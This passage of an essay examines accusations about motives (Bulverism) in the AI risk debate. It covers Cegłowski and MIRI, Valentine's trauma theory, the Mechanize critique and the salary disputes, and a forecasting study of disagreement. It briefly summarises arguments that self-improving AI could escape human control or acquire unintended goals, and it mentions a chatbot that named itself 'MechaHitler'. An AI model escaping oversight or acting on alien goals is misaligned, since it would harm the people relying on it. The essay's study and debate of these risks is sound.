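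Davis is more convincing about what to do when there is a hidden motive. He imagines a factory owner who wants to build on wetlands and an environmentalist who wants to stop him. The regulator can protect birds but not wetlands, so they argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. Neither cares much about the answer, and the public ends up knowing less about birds. If someone could point out what each side wants, the two sides might bargain over the land and leave the science alone. One commenter objected that whoever admits the truth about the birds will still lose before this regulator. That seems right, but it gives at least the regulator a reason to know what both sides want.

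Davis therefore advises people to name a specific motive. If someone changes the subject when you point out a contradiction in what they said, and you tell them "You're in bad faith," they can only deny it. If you instead say "I think you changed the subject because you don't want to be pinned down," they can address the contradiction or give another reason for changing the subject. A reader who often faces such accusations responds by granting that the suspicion is reasonable, explaining why it is wrong, and, if the grounds are unclear, asking what would change the accuser's mind.

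Despite his essay's title, Davis doesn't want people to question motives all the time. He thinks doing so is so difficult that most people should usually stick to the object level and turn to motives only when the other person is stonewalling. He differs from those who assume good faith mainly in treating motives as off-topic rather than presuming them honest. One reviewer of the essay thought he had missed the purpose of assuming good faith, which is to keep people from spiralling into distrust. Kennedy and Pronin's experiments support the reviewer, since accusing someone of a specific bias is still accusing them of bias.

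### Criticism of a whole community

A LessWrong commenter who opposed keeping psychology out of debate said that treating people's minds as private limits how well anyone can understand the world. Minds cause much of what happens, and if a community can't talk about the pressures on its members' thinking, those pressures probably already control it.

There is a serious objection to Arbital's rule. Suppose a group of AI researchers hire one another, fund one another and go to the same parties, while newcomers with doubts drift away. An outsider notices this and says that the group's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. She may be right even if she can't refute any of their arguments, because the doubters' arguments may be missing. But Arbital's wording forbids her to explain at length why the group thinks poorly until she has argued that it is mistaken about AI. The group could go on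 demanding that argument forever, and its members would usually win it because they have spent years on the subject.

Rationalists benefit from rules against guessing at motives because outsiders psychologize them so often, but that doesn't make the rules bad.

The outsider hasn't assumed that the group is wrong about AI, so what she says isn't Bulverism in Lewis's sense, and Arbital's rule would be better if it allowed for this. The commenter who wanted to discuss minds openly also conceded that "you're rationalizing" isn't an argument without evidence. Alexander's exceptions show what that evidence might look like. If the outsider finds that 30 of the 40 people who joined the group with doubts left within two years, compared with only five of the 40 who joined worried, she can tell its members something they may not know. They can check her count, ask the 30 why they left, and show some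 of them the group's arguments.

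## Accusations of bad motives from both sides of the AI risk debate

Few accusations in the AI debate are backed by a count, as the outsider's was. Most are guesses about what someone fears, wants or earns. When judging an accusation, it helps to know whether the accuser argued about AI first, what motive they alleged, and whether that motive would have led to the belief even if the belief were false.

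### Fear of AI as a religion

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. It criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, which argues that an AI able to improve itself could quickly outgrow human control. Cegłowski sets out Bostrom's premises and gives eleven arguments against his case. One is that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk his cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine on a server might not be able to talk people into much either. Another is that intelligence need not bring ambition, since the smartest person Cegłowski ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also argues that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't program ethics correctly on the first try, though that sounds more like a reason to worry. He adds that AI succeeds by pouring data into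 fairly simple networks, which leaves it no obvious way to redesign itself, but his picture of AI is now ten years old.

He mentions religious conversion and a UFO cult before these arguments, but fully compares belief in superintelligence to religion only after them. He says the belief lets "even committed atheists" have the comforts of faith. It includes a godlike being, a feeling of urgency, a need for money and, by his count, four ways to live forever.

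A wish to live forever might make people expect a kind AI whether or not one was coming, but it doesn't explain well why people believe AI will probably kill everyone. Cegłowski could reply that religions have devils too, and he does say that the AI might turn out to be one. That reply would make the explanation fit hopeful and terrified believers equally well, and he offers no evidence that either group came to its belief this way.

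In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The reply answers 22 points, half about AI and half about the people who worry about it. MIRI argues that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. It partly agrees about the roommate, since designers might be able to build an AI with limited ambitions. But it says somebody would have to work on limiting AI systems, because companies profit from systems that solve more and more problems. MIRI also agrees that nobody should try to program all of ethics in one go.

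MIRI responds to the comparison with religion by saying that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at the arguments and results to tell them apart. It gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2+2=4 and one who says that 2+2=5. You can call either of them a clown, but you can derive 0=1 only from the second one's claim. The comparison with religion, like the insult, can be made whether or not the claim is true. If a dangerous superintelligence were coming, the people who noticed would still describe something with enormous powers, insist on acting soon and ask for money.

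MIRI accepts that an idea's weirdness is some evidence against it, but holds that weirdness stops counting once there are good arguments for the idea. It also distrusts the outside view, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims, because people can use it against any claim that is both unusual and correct. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, he would have looked deluded by this standard. But very few people who make such predictions turn out to be right. If 1,000 groups announce the end of the world and one is right, someone who ignores them all is right 999 times. MIRI's better point is that ignoring them all is only sensible when you can tolerate being wrong about the remaining one.

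A LessWrong commenter accused Cegłowski of "classic Bulverism" for a line near the start of the talk. Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope" and adds that so many people take it seriously that "we have to take them seriously." The commenter thought this attacked the supposed source of the idea instead of the idea. The charge doesn't fit that line very well, because Cegłowski hints at where the idea came from but doesn't explain why anyone believes it, and he goes on to argue against it at length.

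It fits the second half of the talk better. There Cegłowski addresses people who may still find the case for danger persuasive after his eleven arguments, and he asks them to distrust it because it resembles a cult. He has a personal reason for this advice. He used to listen to radio shows about UFOs while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that one was about to abduct him. Someone that easily persuaded should be slow to act on a clever argument. But he goes further and tells his audience that belief in superintelligence really is a form of religion. A listener who can't answer the argument for danger has no grounds for treating it as a symptom of religious belief.

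### Fear of AI as early trauma

Rationalists also psychologize one another. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggests that many of the very smart people who fear AI may carry a trauma from before they could speak, something like "Mommy wouldn't hold me." On this account, the infant inside them wants comfort and can cry for it only by making the whole world look horrifying. When such people meet, they confirm each other's horror, which feels a little like comfort but isn't, so the infant cries louder.

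The post contains almost no argument about how dangerous AI is, but it makes some unusual concessions. Valentine thinks the concern is real, isn't sure that trauma explains anything on LessWrong, and admits that the theory might be hard to disprove if it is wrong. Readers who are confident in their view of AI may reasonably ignore the post. In the comments, Valentine's best guess was that the doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated".

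One commenter found Valentine's trauma theory "too much like Bulverism for my taste". Valentine replied that the aim was to agree on signs that would show whether the theory was right. The charge of Bulverism is about half right. Valentine doesn't assume that AI is safe, but does suggest that people exaggerate the danger, and explains why they do so without first showing that they do.

Terror in infancy could explain why people dread AI, whether or not AI is dangerous, but the theory lacks evidence that worried people have such a trauma. One commenter claimed to be more traumatized than most people on LessWrong, yet expected advanced AI to arrive much later than most of them did. Another offered a more ordinary explanation, that nobody has to deal with overdue bills and dirty dishes if the world is about to end. Both explanations fit the same worried people, so we can't tell from their worry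 which one is true.

Some replies suggested ways to get evidence. One commenter thought that predictions of when AI will arrive were more exciting than research into how AI systems work internally, but mattered much less for strategy. If people talk about dates far more than their importance warrants, emotion may be guiding them. The commenter had the impression that this described most people in AI safety, but that a second group was thinking strategically and didn't fit the theory. Someone else proposed using mood questionnaires and heart-rate measurements to see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger. Either method would be better than guessing, although people also feel worse after learning about real dangers.

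Valentine argued that people may be projecting their terror onto the world even if their arguments for doom are very good, and compared this to someone having a panic attack in a burning building, where proving that the building is on fire won't cure the panic. Another commenter answered that the question is still whether there is a fire. If panic has made some of the arguments unreliable, we know less about the danger than we thought, but that doesn't show that we are safe.

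Valentine proposed that if things in 2028 felt basically as they did in mid-2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with fairly short forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He estimated that the test made no sense for about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Another commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be some evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but little about how dangerous it will be. Valentine accepted that the post had failed to engage with people's actual predictions.

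AI has already changed a good deal since mid-2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. So 2028 is unlikely to look like 2025. That doesn't refute the trauma theory, because Valentine expected AI to advance and the mood to darken. People projecting an old terror and people simply following the news would both be more worried now.

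### Profits at Mechanize and salaries at MIRI

Financial motives are easier to check than motives traced to infancy. The company Mechanize has the long-term goal of automating all valuable work in the economy. In November 2025 its founders published a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that training leaves AIs with alien preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution left humans with a taste for ice cream.

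Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can only change genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so the AI's behaviour should follow its training much more closely. They also think the book's examples of alien behaviour look human, such as a chatbot that named itself "MechaHitler" after a human being. They expect a long period in which AIs are neither helpless nor unstoppable, which would give engineers a chance to find and fix problems.

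After these arguments they call the book's method "more theology than science", meaning that it makes untestable claims about ultrapowerful beings and supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares just by calling them religious leaders. Whether or not the comparison is fair, it isn't psychologizing, because it describes how the two men argue rather than why they believe what they do.

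The quarrel about motives began on 27 January 2026, when Vasco Grilo reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good. One commenter called the arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the writers' business is to speed up AI. The commenter would have found the same arguments easier to take seriously from philosophers or researchers without an AI company.

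A second commenter applied the same charge to MIRI, which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, donations would probably dry up and both would lose their jobs. Other people objected that Soares used to be an engineer at Google and Microsoft and could easily go back, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. The second commenter later explained that they had meant to show how easy it is to make such accusations against people you disagree with and to overlook how they apply to your own side, not to claim that money had shaped anybody's beliefs.

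Barnett then called the claim that money had influenced Yudkowsky's views "very weak". He granted that the same claim about himself was more plausible, since he stood to profit far more, but said it didn't match his experience. He had expressed his doubts about AI risk in hundreds of posts, comments and messages since at least 2023, and as far as he remembered, he had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before he did. If he had only wanted money, he could have kept quiet or started a company that called itself safety-focused. He thought friends and social circles influence people's views far more than money does.

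Yudkowsky responded to a rumour that a donor had paid for his high salary so that he could afford to change his mind. He had actually received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from MIRI, and understood that it was partly meant to let him speak or change his mind more freely. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety work wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the world.

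Barnett's history is good evidence that his stake in Mechanize didn't cause his doubts. But money can sustain a belief that began for other reasons. Accepting a strong new argument that AI was dangerous might have embarrassed him somewhat in 2023, but now he could lose his company by doing so. His old posts can't show how he would respond to such an argument today. They also don't show that his original doubts were well founded, since a person can be wrong for years without profiting from it.

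An early view about AI can also influence how someone later earns money. People who think AI is safe are more likely to start AI companies, and people who think it is deadly are more likely to work at MIRI, so we should expect opinions and incomes to correlate even if nobody ever changed their mind for money. One commenter objected to Barnett's defence on different grounds, arguing that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception and that people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves. That may be true in general, but it means that neither profit nor sacrifice would count in Barnett's favour.

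Yudkowsky's two changes of mission are better evidence than an old opinion, because the one in 2001 could have lost him his main supporter. They show that he will tell a donor something unwelcome. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show how he would react to evidence that the danger was small. The gift is useful here because it means he would lose less by saying that the danger was small.

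The person who brought up MIRI's salaries complained that the essay had received only one comment on its substance and many about money. A moderator also suggested that people spend more time on the arguments. The complaint was fair at the time, but later comments on Barnett and colleagues' essay addressed its substance. One argued that adjusting every connection doesn't give engineers fine control, because they make the adjustments with a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA. Another argued that some dangers can't appear until AI is very capable, so it is silly to reject a logical argument about them for lack of empirical evidence. On LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduced the whole text with comments on its possible errors.

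The money could still have affected what the essay left out. A commenter made this point about a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, a model built by Microsoft's partner OpenAI. Its writers may have been sincere, but would Microsoft have published a report calling the model's abilities mere tricks? A reader who worries about this can look for evidence from people with different employers, which is more useful than trying to judge the writers' sincerity.

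### Explanations of the sceptics

The commenter who couldn't read Mechanize in good faith later compared companies that accelerate AI to tobacco companies. Seth Baum had made a more careful version of this comparison in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest intellectual debate, but warned that large companies could have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation, as companies had done with tobacco and industrial chemicals. Baum describes what companies might do with sceptical arguments and doesn't claim that the profit motive explains why sceptics believe them, so his warning isn't Bulverism.

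On the forum, the person who had brought up MIRI's salaries replied that experts agree tobacco is harmful, and that historians have documented how the tobacco companies behaved. Nobody has established the danger of advanced AI that way, and treating AI companies like tobacco companies anyway means ignoring most people with expertise in AI. The same commenter complained that with such weak standards, "anyone can accuse anyone over the thinnest pretext", and that the accusations replace serious engagement with people's arguments. Lewis made the same complaint about Bulverism, but this time it came from a sceptic who didn't use the term.

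Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the concerned side, went further than Baum in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He classified the kinds of scepticism, looked for their root causes, compared them with scepticism about established science, and suggested ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Trying to reduce a belief makes sense once you know it is mistaken, but the comparison with established science takes for granted much of what the sceptics deny. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe are disputing a forecast, rather than a long record of temperatures as people who doubt global warming are.

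Sceptics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Cegłowski worried that it would draw attention away from surveillance and from the ways people use AI to exploit each other. In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained this kind of complaint by its motive. The post's title calls "X distracts from Y" a thinly disguised fight over group status and politics. Status could lead people to make the complaint whether or not it was true, since two groups that want the same audience have a reason to call each other a distraction. But it can also be true, because attention is limited and one cause sometimes crowds out another.

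MIRI had answered Cegłowski's version of the complaint without mentioning status. It expected attention to one danger of AI to increase attention to related ones, and thought work on the long-term problems needed to start early because they were harder. Researchers could check the first claim by looking at whether newspapers and governments gave less attention to present harms as they gave more to extinction. If attention to present harms didn't fall, the complaint would be wrong even if the people making it had good motives.

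Some writers prefer not to discuss the people at all. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* acknowledges that a lot could be said about Yudkowsky as a person, but says none of it is worth the reader's time when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction.

### Asking both sides for their reasons

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and had them debate it. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

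The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

The participants also considered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low wellbeing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have such severe effects, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These forecasts weaken any Bulverist claim, based on the previous result, that one side or the other was beyond the reach of argument. The study didn't measure anyone's motives, and 22 people are a small sample, but a sceptic in denial about AI would be unlikely to give a 30% chance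 of such severe harm.
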